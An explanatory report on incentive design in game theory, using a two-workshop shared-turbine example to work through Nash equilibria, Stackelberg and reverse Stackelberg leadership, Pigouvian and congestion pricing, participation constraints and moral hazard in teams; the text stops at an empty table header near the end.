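# How a coordinator designs incentives to steer self-interested players toward a target outcome

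## The coordinator's problem and the game the players share

Incentive design is the study of how an authority can influence people's choices when it cannot dictate them. For example, a power company can make electricity cheaper at noon so that customers run their washing machines then, and a city can charge tolls on crowded roads so that some drivers take other routes. Economists, game theorists and control engineers have all studied this problem, often using different names for the same parties. They may call the authority a leader, principal or planner, and the people it tries to influence followers, agents or users. In this report, the authority is the coordinator and the people are the players.

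The coordinator's problem is hard because, in most cases of interest, players respond to each other as well as to the coordinator. The coordinator therefore has to work out where the whole group will end up. Researchers have proposed quite different incentives: a fixed price per unit, a rule that ties payments to observed behaviour, payments large enough to leave only one possible outcome, prices that change while the players are still learning, and schemes for players who misjudge risk. All of them start from the same structure, and a two-player game is enough to show most of it.

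### A payoff in three parts

Suppose that two neighbouring workshops share a wind turbine, which will produce 10 units of electricity tomorrow afternoon. Under their supply contract both workshops pay a penalty if their combined use misses 10, in either direction. Moving work into the afternoon is a nuisance, and the nuisance grows faster than the amount of work moved. If user 1 takes x1 units and user 2 takes x2, their costs are

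User 1: x1²/2 + (x1 + x2 − 10)²

User 2: x2² + (x1 + x2 − 10)²

The first term in each line is a private cost, which depends only on what that user does. The second term is common to both. It is a shared benefit written as a cost: the closer the total comes to 10, the better for everyone. A coordinator can add a third part, the incentive. If it pays a subsidy of s per unit, user 1's cost falls by s times x1 and user 2's by s times x2. Game theorists usually speak of payoffs, which are costs with the sign reversed, so that

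payoff = shared benefit − private cost + incentive.

Many familiar problems have this form. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) gives two examples: a team whose members all gain from a joint result while each bears the cost of its own effort, and herders who graze their goats on common land. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (2025), describes an electricity version. All the customers lose an amount proportional to the square of the gap between their actual and planned average consumption, and the coordinator sets a price per unit for each customer. The workshops' game is similar but has simpler numbers.

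### What the players do without an incentive

User 1 cannot control x2, so it chooses x1 taking x2 as given. One more unit adds x1 to its nuisance (the slope of x1²/2) and cuts its penalty by 2(10 − x1 − x2). User 1 stops where the two are equal, which gives its best response, x1 = (20 − 2·x2)/3. User 2's nuisance rises by 2·x2 with the next unit, so the same reasoning gives x2 = 5 − x1/2.

The only solution to both equations is x1 = 5 and x2 = 2.5, a total of 7.5. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only its own. At (5, 2.5), the next unit would add 5 to either user's nuisance and take 5 off its penalty, so neither has a reason to change its action.

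The total stops so far short of 10 because each user considers only its own saving. When user 1 takes one more unit, the penalty falls by about 5 for each user, but user 1 ignores user 2's saving. Economists call such an effect of one player's action on another's payoff an externality. Minimising the sum of the two costs takes both savings into account and gives x1 ≈ 5.71 and x2 ≈ 2.86, a total of about 8.57. Both users are better off there than at the equilibrium, with user 1's cost falling from 18.75 to 18.37 and user 2's from 12.5 to 10.2.

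The users will not reach this outcome by themselves. If user 2 took 2.86 units, user 1's best response would be 4.76 rather than 5.71. User 1 would rely more on its neighbour, which economists call free riding.

The externality can also be negative. *Incentive Mechanisms to Prevent Efficiency Loss of Non-Profit Utilities* (2019) proves that, in a model of an electricity system, every user consumes at least as much at the Nash equilibrium as at the joint optimum. This is the tragedy of the commons, and it occurs because the users share the burden of each one's extra consumption. In the workshops' game, one more unit helps the neighbour while the total is below 10 and hurts it above 10, so whether a coordinator should encourage or discourage use depends on the current total.

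There is a neat way to see both the equilibrium and its defect. Take the function

x1²/2 + x2² + (x1 + x2 − 10)²,

which contains each private cost once and the common penalty once. If user 1 changes x1, this function changes by exactly as much as user 1's own cost does, and the same holds for user 2. A function with this property is a potential function. Its lowest point is (5, 2.5), so the two users, each looking after itself, behave as if they were jointly minimising it. (With payoffs in place of costs, one looks for the highest point.) Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that every game with a shared benefit and private terms of this kind has a potential function. If some players care more about the shared benefit than others, each private term enters divided by that player's weight.

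The defect is that the potential function counts the shared penalty once, while the sum of the users' costs counts it twice, once for each user. With a hundred users, the sum would count it a hundred times and the potential function would still count it once.

### The coordinator moves first

The coordinator announces s to all users before they choose. The idea of one party choosing in anticipation of another's reaction goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). He studied markets with two sellers, starting from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot had published in 1838. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) works through both models in general form, and a numerical example shows how they differ.

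Two firms make the same good. If they sell nothing, the price is 12 above the cost of making a unit, and it drops by 1 with each unit either firm sells. In Cournot's version, both firms choose at once. Each firm's best response is to subtract the other's output from 12 and make half the result, so both make 4 units and earn 16. In Stackelberg's version, firm 1 chooses its output knowing how firm 2 will respond. It makes 6 units, firm 2 responds with 3, and they earn 18 and 9. Firm 2 decides the same way in both versions, so firm 1 does better only because it anticipates the response.

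Firm 1 also has to be unable to change its output later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would rather make 4.5 than 6, and if firm 2 expected that cut, firm 1 would lose its advantage. Similarly, users would not respond to a subsidy that the coordinator could withdraw after they had acted. The economist Eric Maskin has remarked that von Stackelberg's model anticipated by many years subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out plans that a player would abandon when it came time to carry them out.

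The word "follower" comes partly from a choice of translation. Wassily Leontief, an early reviewer, translated von Stackelberg's verb as "to follow", whereas the 2011 translators preferred "to orientate oneself". The word is also slightly misleading about timing. In *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) point out that the leader is the player who announces its strategy first, and that it may well act last, as a coordinator does when it promises to reward whatever it later observes.

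Mathematicians call the general version two-level, or bilevel, optimisation. At the lower level, the players reach an equilibrium for each possible value of the incentive. At the upper level, the coordinator picks the value whose equilibrium it likes best. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a typical modern statement. Each player's cost is a private function of everyone's actions plus a price times the player's own action. A response map gives the equilibrium for each set of prices, and the coordinator chooses the prices that minimise its own objective. The paper shows that each set of prices has exactly one equilibrium if, roughly, each player's marginal cost rises fast enough with its own action compared with the influence of the other players. The workshops' game satisfies this curvature condition. Where one incentive can lead to several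 equilibria, the coordinator must also guess which one will occur. *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) explains how the optimistic and pessimistic guesses define two different problems.

For the workshops the whole procedure fits in a few lines. Suppose that the coordinator wants the total to be 10.

1. Fix a subsidy s. User 1 now stops where x1 = 2(10 − x1 − x2) + s, and user 2 where 2·x2 = 2(10 − x1 − x2) + s.
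2. Solve the two equations together. The result is x1 = 5 + 0.25s and x2 = 2.5 + 0.125s, so the total is 7.5 + 0.375s. This is the response map.
3. Choose s so that the total is 10. This requires 0.375s = 2.5, or s = 20/3, about 6.67.

At that subsidy user 1 takes 6.67 units and user 2 takes 3.33.

Mistakes happen in step 2. Suppose the coordinator asked each user separately how it would react to a subsidy if its neighbour did not change. User 1 would truthfully say it would add a third of a unit for each 1 of subsidy, and user 2 would say a quarter. The coordinator would then expect the total to rise by 0.583 per 1 of subsidy and offer about 4.29. The total would reach only 9.11, because each user cuts back a little when it sees the other doing more.

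Misjudging the private costs does similar damage. A coordinator who believed that user 2's nuisance was as mild as user 1's would calculate that s = 5 was enough, and the total would come to 9.375. Salas mentions an interpretation of two-level problems that fits this case well, in which the leader is the only decision-maker and holds a model of the follower. How well the announcement works then depends on how accurate the model is. In practice the coordinator rarely knows the players' costs, and Vasileiou and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of the field.

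### Ten is the coordinator's number

A total of 10 is not the best total once the users' own costs are counted, even though the penalty vanishes there. The table compares three outcomes, with costs before any subsidy.

| Outcome | Subsidy per unit | x1 | x2 | Total | User 1's cost | User 2's cost | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
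| Lowest sum of costs | 2.86 | 5.71 | 2.86 | 8.57 | 18.37 | 10.2 | 28.57 |
| Coordinator's target | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10 | 22.22 | 11.11 | 33.33 |

The sum of the two users' costs is lowest at a total of 8.57, the welfare optimum, and a subsidy of 2.86 per unit is enough to produce it. Raising the total to 10 removes the rest of the penalty, but the extra nuisance outweighs the saving. The sum of costs is then 33.33, compared with 31.25 if the coordinator had done nothing.

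The two users may not complain, because the coordinator's 66.67 in subsidies leaves both much better off as long as someone else provides the money. If the coordinator collected that sum back from them as a fixed charge, the pair would be about 2 worse off than with no scheme.

So the target needs a justification from outside the game. For example, wasted wind power might mean that a gas plant runs somewhere else and pollutes the air of people who are not party to the contract. But the two-level calculation works equally well whether or not the target is justified. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues include an example in which a coordinator steers a group of electricity buyers towards a chosen level of the shared benefit. The highest possible level is zero, and they try targets of −4, −4.5 and −5. Any reachable level would do, because the example is there to test a method. A scheme can therefore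 reach its target without making the players better off.

If the total has to be 10, a split of 6.67 and 3.33 causes the least total nuisance, because both users then face the same nuisance from their last unit. A uniform subsidy produces this split by itself. A coordinator who wanted a different split, for fairness for instance, would need to set a different subsidy for each user.

### Substitutes and complements

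The workshops get in each other's way, so user 1 wants to use two thirds of a unit less for every unit that user 2 adds. Actions are strategic substitutes when a player wants to do less as others do more, and strategic complements when the player wants to do more.

The workshops' actions are substitutes because the penalty is a square. The further the total is below 10, the more one extra unit reduces the penalty, so when one workshop closes part of the gap, the other has less reason to close the rest. For example, a subsidy of 4 per unit for user 1 alone raises x1 from 5 to 7, but user 2 responds by cutting x2 from 2.5 to 1.5, so the total rises by only half of user 1's increase.

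Housemates who share a kitchen play this game. Everyone likes a clean kitchen, but nobody likes cleaning. The more one person cleans, the less the others gain by cleaning too, so they leave the kitchen as it is. Usually one person does most of the work and the kitchen is somewhat dirtier than they would all like. It is rarely neglected completely, because the dirtier it gets, the more worthwhile it is for somebody to clean it.

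With complements this safety valve is missing. Suppose a car is stuck in the snow and it takes two neighbours to push it out. Pushing takes 1 unit of effort from each, and a clear road is worth 3 units of effort to each. If both push, each gains 2. If only one pushes, the car stays put and that neighbour loses 1. Each neighbour wants to push only if the other does, so the game has two equilibria in which each neighbour makes a definite choice, one where both push and one where neither does. The benefit is shared, as with the clean kitchen, but here one person's effort raises the value of the other's, and the outcome tends to be all or nothing.

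A game can have externalities without strategic effects, although the two are easy to confuse. In the electricity example of Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, the shared benefit is a sum of separate terms, one for each buyer's distance from a desired consumption of 4. Each buyer's choice affects everybody's payoff, so there is an externality, but no buyer's best choice depends on what the others do. The actions are therefore neither substitutes nor complements, and a coordinator could treat the buyers one at a time. In their earlier paper, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues call their model a coordination game, a name that many readers will associate with the stuck car, but its squared gap between actual and planned use makes the customers' actions substitutes, as with the workshops.

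In the workshops' game, every small increase in the subsidy produces a small increase in use, so a coordinator who falls short can pay a little more. But in the snow example, a bonus of 0.9 for each person who pushes may have no effect, because a neighbour who expects to push alone still stands to lose 0.1.

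## Setting a price per unit so that the target becomes an equilibrium

The subsidy of 6.67 that brought the workshops to a total of 10 was a fixed price per unit, the simplest incentive a coordinator can offer. There is a strong case for using nothing more elaborate, because a price is easy to announce and collect, and in games like the workshops', a coordinator who knows enough about the players can use prices to make almost any target the only equilibrium.

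### Charging players for their effect on others

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investment earns for the person who makes it with what it adds to the income of society. The two differ when some of the benefit or harm falls on other people without any payment. Rabbits from a landowner's game preserve overrun the neighbour's fields, and a lamp at a householder's door also lights the street. Without intervention, people keep too much game and put up too few lamps. Pigou proposed that the state correct this with taxes and "bounties", his word for subsidies.

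The right price is the effect of one more unit on everyone else, measured at the outcome with the lowest total cost. For the workshops, this outcome is (5.71, 2.86), where the total falls 1.43 short of 10. One more unit from either workshop would save the other 2 × 1.43, or 2.86, in penalties, so a subsidy of 2.86 per unit was enough to produce this outcome.

Pigou did not think prices would always be enough. Where people's choices affect each other in very complicated ways, as in the layout of a town, he wanted an authority with direct control as well.

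### Prices that follow behaviour

To calculate Pigou's price, the coordinator has to know the best outcome in advance, which depends on costs that only the players know. *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) describes a road toll that doesn't require this knowledge. The toll on each street changes with the traffic and equals the number of drivers on the street times the delay that one more driver causes each of them. If 1,000 drivers are on a street and another car would slow each of them by a hundredth of a minute, the toll is worth 10 minutes of a driver's time. The authority can set the toll by counting cars and knowing how traffic affects speed, without knowing how many people want to travel or how much a trip is worth to them.

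The workshops' game shows why this works. Its potential function counts the shared penalty only once. Now suppose that the coordinator charges each workshop its neighbour's penalty on top of its own. User 1's cost becomes x1²/2 + 2(x1 + x2 − 10)², user 2's becomes x2² + 2(x1 + x2 − 10)², and the potential function becomes

x1²/2 + x2² + 2(x1 + x2 − 10)².

This is the sum of the two users' original costs, so the users now minimise the total cost by acting in their own interest. The coordinator needs the penalty formula, which is in the supply contract, but no information about anyone's nuisance.

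Sandholm proves that his tolls do the same for drivers, whose potential function becomes the total delay. He assumes only that, on the whole, better routes gain drivers, and that some drivers switch whenever anyone could do better, so drivers need not calculate an equilibrium. Every such adjustment reduces the total delay, and drivers reach the best pattern from any starting point, provided that delays do not level off too sharply as traffic grows. Once traffic has settled, the authority can freeze the tolls at their current values, and drivers will return to the best pattern after a disturbance. Singapore already has the technology for such tolls. It has charged drivers to enter its centre since 1975, and its electronic gantries, in use since 1998, can vary the charge by road and by congestion.

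*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) later extended the result to drivers who also choose when to leave, to computer networks and to pollution. The main condition is that the players' total payoff from the shared part of the game is concave, meaning that extra use does more and more harm, or less and less good. The coordinator can also add effects on outsiders to the price, which provides the missing justification for the workshops' target of 10. If every unit of wind power they use spares other people harm worth 6.67, then 6.67 is the right subsidy and 10 is the best total.

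Concavity usually fails when players benefit from doing the same thing, such as using the same file format. Prices equal to the current externality still make the best outcome an equilibrium, but often not the only one. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, shows that players who usually choose the better option but occasionally make mistakes will, in the long run, spend nearly all their time at the best outcome. He acknowledges that the wait to reach it can grow exponentially with the number of players.

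Sandholm's tolls also rely on the assumption that all drivers value their time equally. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, drops this assumption. The right toll on a road then depends on how many of its drivers are in a hurry, which an authority that only counts cars cannot observe. Even if the authority could observe this, tolls that match the current externality might not lead drivers to the best pattern, because the total payoff is no longer concave. Fujishima instead works out the best mix of drivers for each road and sets tolls as if that mix were already there. On a simple network with two types of driver, this brings traffic to the best pattern under one standard model of adjustment. But the authority must know how the value of time varies across the population, which Sandholm's scheme did not require.

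### The price that supports a chosen target

All these prices lead to the outcome that is best for the group, or for the group and some outsiders. A coordinator may have a different target. Suppose it wants user 1 to take 6 units and user 2 to take 4, perhaps because it considers this fairer than 6.67 and 3.33. At (6, 4) the total is 10, so the next unit saves nothing in penalties. It would add 6 to user 1's nuisance if user 1 took it, or 2 × 4 = 8 to user 2's if user 2 did. A subsidy of 6 per unit for user 1 and 8 for user 2 cancels these amounts, so neither user wants to change its use.

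For any target, the price that supports it is minus the player's marginal cost at the target. In symbols, if ℓi is player i's own cost without incentives and x† is the target, then

pi = −∂ℓi/∂xi, evaluated at x†.

A positive price is a charge and a negative one is a subsidy. The table compares this price with Pigou's at both targets. The amounts are for the next unit.

| Target | User | Nuisance | Own penalty saved | Subsidy needed | Neighbour's penalty saved |
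|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (6, 4) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| (5.71, 2.86) | 1 | 5.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| (5.71, 2.86) | 2 | 5.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

At the welfare optimum, the subsidy needed equals the externality, which is the saving to the neighbour. At (6, 4) the externality is zero, so a Pigouvian subsidy there would be zero. In general, the equality at the optimum follows from the definition in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), where a player's externality is the marginal cost to the group minus the marginal cost to the player. At the group's optimum the marginal cost to the group is zero, so the externality equals minus the player's own marginal cost, which is the supporting price.

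The target (6, 4) also requires a different price for each user, so the coordinator has to know who used each unit. If the workshops could record each other's use, they would book as much as possible under user 2 and collect 8 for it. Different prices can be necessary even when the only aim is efficiency. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) gives the example of a road network with paid fast lanes, where a fee on each road equal to its marginal externality reproduces the best traffic flow, but a single price for the whole network can be inefficient.

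### Why a straight line is enough

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* that, for a large class of games, a coordinator gains no advantage from a more complicated schedule, such as a subsidy rate that changes with the amount used. Their result requires the players' costs to be diagonally strictly convex. To check this, one changes the actions slightly from any starting combination, multiplies the change in each player's action by the resulting change in its marginal cost, and adds up the products, with a fixed positive weight for each player if necessary. The sum must always be positive. For changes d1 and d2 in the workshops' game, the sum is 3d1² + 4d1d2 + 4d2², which is positive unless both changes are zero.

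They then consider every smooth, convex charge that depends only on a player's own action. Convex means here that the charge for the next unit never falls as the player does more, or that a subsidy per unit never rises. Among these rules, the best is a price per unit plus a constant:

γi(x) = pi·xi + (ui† − pi·xi†),

where γi is what player i pays, pi is the supporting price and ui† is the total that the coordinator wants player i to pay at the target. Any rule that makes the target an equilibrium must have the slope pi there, and it must also charge ui† there. The straight line is therefore the tangent to every such rule at the target, and a convex curve never drops below its tangent. So no other rule in the class charges the player less at any action.

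The straight line is "best" in the sense that it costs the players the least. All the rules cost the coordinator the same at the target, but the straight line gives the largest subsidy away from it. For example, the coordinator could instead pay user 1 the usual 6 per unit minus (x1 − 6)². Both schedules pay 36 at the target of 6 units, but if user 1 took only 5 units, the straight line would pay 30 and the curved one 29.

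Any convex charge also leaves the game with a single equilibrium, because it can only strengthen the condition on the players' costs. The result does not cover a lump-sum bonus for reaching 6 units, which is not convex, or any rule that depends on the other players' actions.

### Whether the players want to take part

The constant in the formula does not affect what a player does after joining the scheme, but it can affect whether the player joins. Without the scheme, the costs of users 1 and 2 are 18.75 and 12.5. At (6, 4), their costs before payments are 18 and 16. User 1 is 0.75 better off, but user 2 is 3.5 worse off and needs compensation to join.

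Subsidies of 6 and 8 per unit alone would more than cover this, but they would cost the coordinator 68, much of it for units that the users would have taken anyway. The coordinator can recover nearly all of it with the constant, a fixed fee of 36.75 for user 1 and 28.5 for user 2, which leaves each exactly as well off as with no scheme. On balance, user 1 pays 0.75 and user 2 receives 3.5, so the coordinator spends 2.75. User 2's contract could also be written as a payment of 8 for every unit above 3.56 and a charge of 8 for every unit below.

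Someone outside the game has to provide the remaining 2.75, which is the gap between the users' total cost at the target, 34, and their total cost without a scheme, 31.25. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study a coordinator that can only move money between the players. They require that no player ends up worse off than before, a condition economists call individual rationality. Transfers between the players cannot change their total payoff, so that total must be at least as high at the target as at the start. This rules out (6, 4). For the workshops, the highest total use that meets this condition is about 9.64.

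The welfare optimum passes with a surplus of 2.68. Yan and colleagues show that the coordinator can divide such a surplus in any proportions after restoring everyone to the starting position. If the workshops share it equally, user 2 should make a net payment of about 0.96 to user 1. To arrange this, each workshop can pay the other 2.86 per unit that the other takes, and user 1 can return a fixed 7.21 to user 2. The budget then balances whatever the workshops do.

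Yan and colleagues add a third requirement, Pareto efficiency: after the transfers, no joint change of actions could make one player better off without harming another. This restricts the target further only when there are two players. At an equilibrium, a small change in a user's own action barely affects that user, and if money only moves between two users, any gain to the pair goes to the other one. If each user could make a small change that benefited the pair, both could do so and both would gain. So at least one of them must already be using the amount that minimises the total cost, given what the other does. For the workshops, this lowers the highest possible total from 9.64 to about 9.08.

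The same paper describes a paradox for coordinators that want to favour one player. Giving extra weight to that player's payoff moves the target away from the outcome with the largest total payoff, so there is less surplus to share. With enough extra weight, the surplus can disappear, and then nobody gains, not even the favoured player.

These results compare the scheme with no scheme for anyone, but a workshop may do better still by staying out while its neighbour joins. If user 1 declined and user 2 still received 8 per unit, they would settle at 3 and 5.5 units, and user 1's cost would be only 6.75. User 2 could cut its cost to 2 in the same way. To keep both in the scheme at (6, 4), the coordinator would have to pay them a net 11.25 and 14, or 25.25 in total, about nine times the earlier figure. Commuters in Sandholm's model cannot free ride like this. Someone who stays at home causes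 no delay and gains nothing from clearer roads, so the right price for staying at home is zero.

### What the coordinator takes for granted

To set the supporting prices, the coordinator needs to know only each player's marginal cost at the target, not the rest of its cost curve, as long as the curvature condition holds. But it must know that marginal cost accurately. If the coordinator again assumed that user 2's nuisance was as mild as user 1's, it would offer user 2 a price of 4 instead of 8. The workshops would then settle at 7 and 2.5, with user 2 doing little more than half of its share. A coordinator that can repeat the game may learn the true costs from such responses.

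The price must also lead to only one equilibrium. Diagonal strict convexity guarantees this for the workshops, but nothing guarantees it for the neighbours with the stuck car. Prices can also fail when players choose between whole options, such as routes. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) gives an example of an emissions limit that traffic could meet but that no set of prices can achieve. When emissions on each road are proportional to its traffic, though, prices can achieve any limit above the lowest feasible one. The problem is larger when there are so few drivers that each noticeably affects the others. Even the best tolls can then leave the equilibrium far from the optimum, according to *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026).

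Lastly, the players have to respond to the price as the calculation assumes. User 1 stops at 6 units because it weighs a subsidy of 6 against a nuisance of 6. If both workshops treated each 1 of subsidy as worth only 0.80, they would settle at 5.8 and 3.7 units, even if the coordinator knew their costs correctly.

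## Announcing a rule that responds to what the players do

A subsidy of 6 per unit is already a promise about how the coordinator will respond, because the amount user 1 receives depends on how much user 1 takes. In the late 1970s control theorists, who study how to steer systems such as machines and power grids, worked out what a coordinator can achieve with such promises. The response can be money or anything else that the coordinator controls and the players care about, such as access or the coordinator's own use of a shared resource.

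Being free to announce a rule instead of a fixed number never leaves a coordinator worse off, because it can always choose a rule that gives the same number whatever the players do. Often the coordinator gains a great deal. Ho and colleagues recount that Başar and Selbuz, in a 1979 paper, and several other researchers independently found rules that gave the leader the best result it could have achieved by choosing the follower's action as well as its own. Ho and colleagues called the problem "reversed Stackelberg" because the leader still announces first but now acts last. Olsder (2009) used "inverse" in *Phenomena in Inverse Stackelberg Games, Part 2*, and Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) used "reverse" in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*.

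### Drawing the rule

Groot and colleagues give a small example. The coordinator chooses a number L, one player chooses a number F, and their costs are

Coordinator: (F − 5)² + L²

Player: L² + F² − L·F

The coordinator wants the player to choose 5 and would rather do nothing itself. If it announces L = 0, the player chooses F = 0 and the coordinator's cost is 25. The best fixed number it can announce is L = 2. The player then chooses F = 1, and the coordinator's cost falls only to 20.

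With a rule, the coordinator can do better in four steps.

1. Choose the target as if the coordinator controlled both numbers. This is L = 0 and F = 5, where its cost is zero.
2. Find the combinations that the player likes exactly as much as the target. The player's cost at the target is 25, so these are the points where L² + F² − L·F = 25. They form an ellipse, and the player prefers every point inside it to the target.
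3. Find the direction of the ellipse at the target. One more unit of F would add 10 to the player's cost there, and one more unit of L would take off 5. The player is therefore indifferent to a small increase in F if L rises by twice as much.
4. Announce the straight line through the target in that direction, L = 2F − 10.

The line touches the ellipse only at the target, so every other combination the player can reach gives it a higher cost. If the player chose F = 4, the coordinator would respond with −2 and the player's cost would be 28. If it chose F = 0, the response would be −10 and the cost 100. The player therefore chooses F = 5, and the coordinator's response is 0.

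The player is much worse off, with a cost of 25 compared with 3 under the best fixed number. Groot and colleagues point out that economists' contract models let the follower reject a bad offer, while the usual reverse Stackelberg model does not. A player with that option would reject this scheme.

The coordinator can gain at the players' expense in other settings too. *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games* (Gupta, Deepak and colleagues, 2015) studies games in which players take turns moving a token around a network forever, collecting rewards on the way. In one three-player example, the leader earns 0 per move at the Nash equilibrium, 1 if it can commit to its own moves, and 8 if it can also promise to pay another player for cooperating. The third player's payoff falls from −1 to −2 to −9, and the three players' payoffs add up to zero in each case.

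A price per unit plus a fixed charge is a simple rule of this kind. Ho and colleagues describe a power company that uses one to sell its entire capacity and earn exactly the profit its regulator allows.

A rule can also get players to reveal what they know. Suppose a company's headquarters has to divide resources between two divisions, and only the divisions know how well they would use their share. If each keeps its own profit, each will exaggerate how well it would do. Ho and colleagues describe giving each division a bonus equal to the other's profit, calculated from the other's report. The divisions then pursue the joint result, as the workshops do when each also pays its neighbour's penalty, and they gain nothing by misreporting. In 1982 Ho, Luh and Olsder compared such rules with voting systems that give people no reason to lie about their preferences. Groot and colleagues think the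 comparison is imperfect because a voting system, unlike the coordinator, doesn't favour a particular outcome.

### When no straight rule works

The coordinator's action has to affect the player's cost at the target. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, h measures how strongly the coordinator's action affects the player, and part of the rule's slope is 3/h. Halving h doubles that part, and when h is zero the coordinator cannot influence the player through threats or promises. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II*, report that some influence at the target is also enough for a rule to work when the player's cost is smooth and suitably curved.

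If the player's indifference curve has a dent and the target lies in it, every straight line through the target also passes through points that the player likes better. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016), in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games*, prove that a leader with a single instrument then has no straight-line rule that leads the player to the target. A leader with two instruments sometimes has one, because a line in three dimensions can touch the player's indifference surface at the target without cutting through it.

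A nonlinear rule may achieve a target outcome that a linear rule cannot, or at least come close to it. The 2012 survey describes an internet provider that charges a customer according to the bandwidth they use. The provider cannot achieve its ideal outcome exactly, but a price with a squared term can bring the customer as close to it as the provider likes.

The coordinator also has to know the shape of the player's indifference curve. Suppose, in the example above, that the coordinator believed the player's own cost was F² when it was actually 2F². Under the rule L = 2F − 10, the player would choose 3.75, and the coordinator's cost would be 7.8. This is well short of the ideal, but the coordinator could not get its cost below 23.5 by announcing a fixed number.

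### A rule for a system that keeps changing

These rules all aim at one target, but a grid operator needs the right response at every voltage, and the voltage constantly changes. If the operator kept announcing new prices, disturbances would last until the next announcement. Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, instead look for one rule that stays fixed for a long time and works in every state of the system. Their example is Switzerland, where the transmission operator pays local networks and power plants for reactive power, which shifts the voltage without delivering energy. The payment depends on the current voltage, and the participants respond to it on their own.

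In their model, the payment per unit of help is proportional to the system's distance from the desired state. In one of their examples, the state loses 60% of its value each period, and the coordinator wants to hold it at 1. The follower can add an amount u at a cost of u². The coordinator pays k times the current shortfall for each unit, so the follower adds k/2 times the shortfall. If the scheme runs for a very long time, the best k is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the state settles at 0.58 instead of dropping to zero. The coordinator's cost per period, including payments, falls from 1 to 0.42. The coordinator could push the state closer to 1, but the extra payments would outweigh the benefit.

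The best k does not depend on the follower's cost. If u cost the follower twice as much, the state would settle at only 0.41, but 1.67 would still be the best choice. A larger k brings more effort and more expense, and a change in the follower's cost scales both effects equally. This helps because the coordinator can usually only estimate that cost. Matt and colleagues prove the result only for systems that have a single state variable and a long horizon and that remain stable. In this example, a follower whose cost was below about 0.6 times u² would overreact to k = 1.67, and the state would swing more and more widely.

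The analysis also assumes that the follower maximises only its current profit. Matt and colleagues consider this reasonable for followers who cannot forecast the system or who care little about later payments. A follower who looked ahead would notice that its help reduces the shortfall and so lowers its own future price. With the numbers above, it could supply a steady 0.22 units per period instead of 0.35 and earn one and a half times as much. The state would then settle at 0.37. This follower would have a reason to hold back even if the coordinator knew everything, unlike players who hold back to mislead a coordinator that is still learning their costs.

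Matt and colleagues leave far-sighted followers, and groups of followers who might collude, to future work.

### When the coordinator sees only the total

All the rules so far require the coordinator to observe each player's action, or at least the player's report. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups where the coordinator can see only the joint result.

Suppose two partners run a firm. Each hour of work brings in 10, and working h hours costs a partner h²/2 in effort. The best plan for the pair is 10 hours each, which brings in 200 at a total effort cost of 100. If they split the revenue equally, each partner gets only 5 from an extra hour and stops after 5 hours. Their joint surplus is then 75 instead of 100.

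Holmstrom proved that no other way of sharing the takings solves this, as long as the shares depend only on the total and always add up to it. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. Suppose the takings are 1 short of 200. One partner must have saved effort worth about 1, but nobody can tell which. To deter both, the rule has to cut each partner's pay by at least 1, or 2 altogether. The takings have fallen by only 1, so the other 1 has to leave the firm. The workshops could balance their budget at the welfare optimum, paying each other 2.86 per unit, only because their meters recorded who used what.

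The partners can reach the best plan if an outsider is allowed to keep some of the money. For example, the firm could pay each partner 90 if the takings reach 200 and nothing otherwise. If one partner works 10 hours, the other gains 40 by doing the same and can gain nothing by working less. The outsider keeps the remaining 20, or all the takings if they fall short. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for an owner, and as an advantage that firms with outside owners have over partnerships.

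Regulators face the same problem when they can measure the pollution in a lake but not the run-off from each farm. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) reviews the proposed schemes. Suppose that 20 farms surround a lake and each extra kilogram of fertiliser in it does 5 of damage. The regulator can charge every farm 5 for every kilogram in the lake, whoever put it there. A farm that holds back one kilogram then saves 5, just as it would if the regulator could measure its run-off and charge it 5 per kilogram.

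The drawback is that the regulator collects 100 for each kilogram, which does damage of only 5. If the farms colluded, they would cut back too far, because each kilogram costs them 100 jointly. Segerson's review describes the remedy of charging only for pollution above the efficient level. If all the farms behave efficiently, they pay nothing and have no bill to reduce by colluding.

Fixed bonuses and penalties are simpler and more common in practice. Fishery managers set a limit for a whole fleet and close the fishery when the fleet reaches it, as with the limit on sea turtles accidentally caught by Hawaiian swordfish boats. Regulators sometimes threaten an entire industry with costly rules if its total emissions do not fall.

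A bonus of this kind can bring the workshops to (6, 4). The coordinator pays user 1 a bonus of 7 and user 2 a bonus of 9, but only if their total reaches 10.

| Situation | User 1's cost after any bonus | User 2's cost after any bonus |
|---|---|---|
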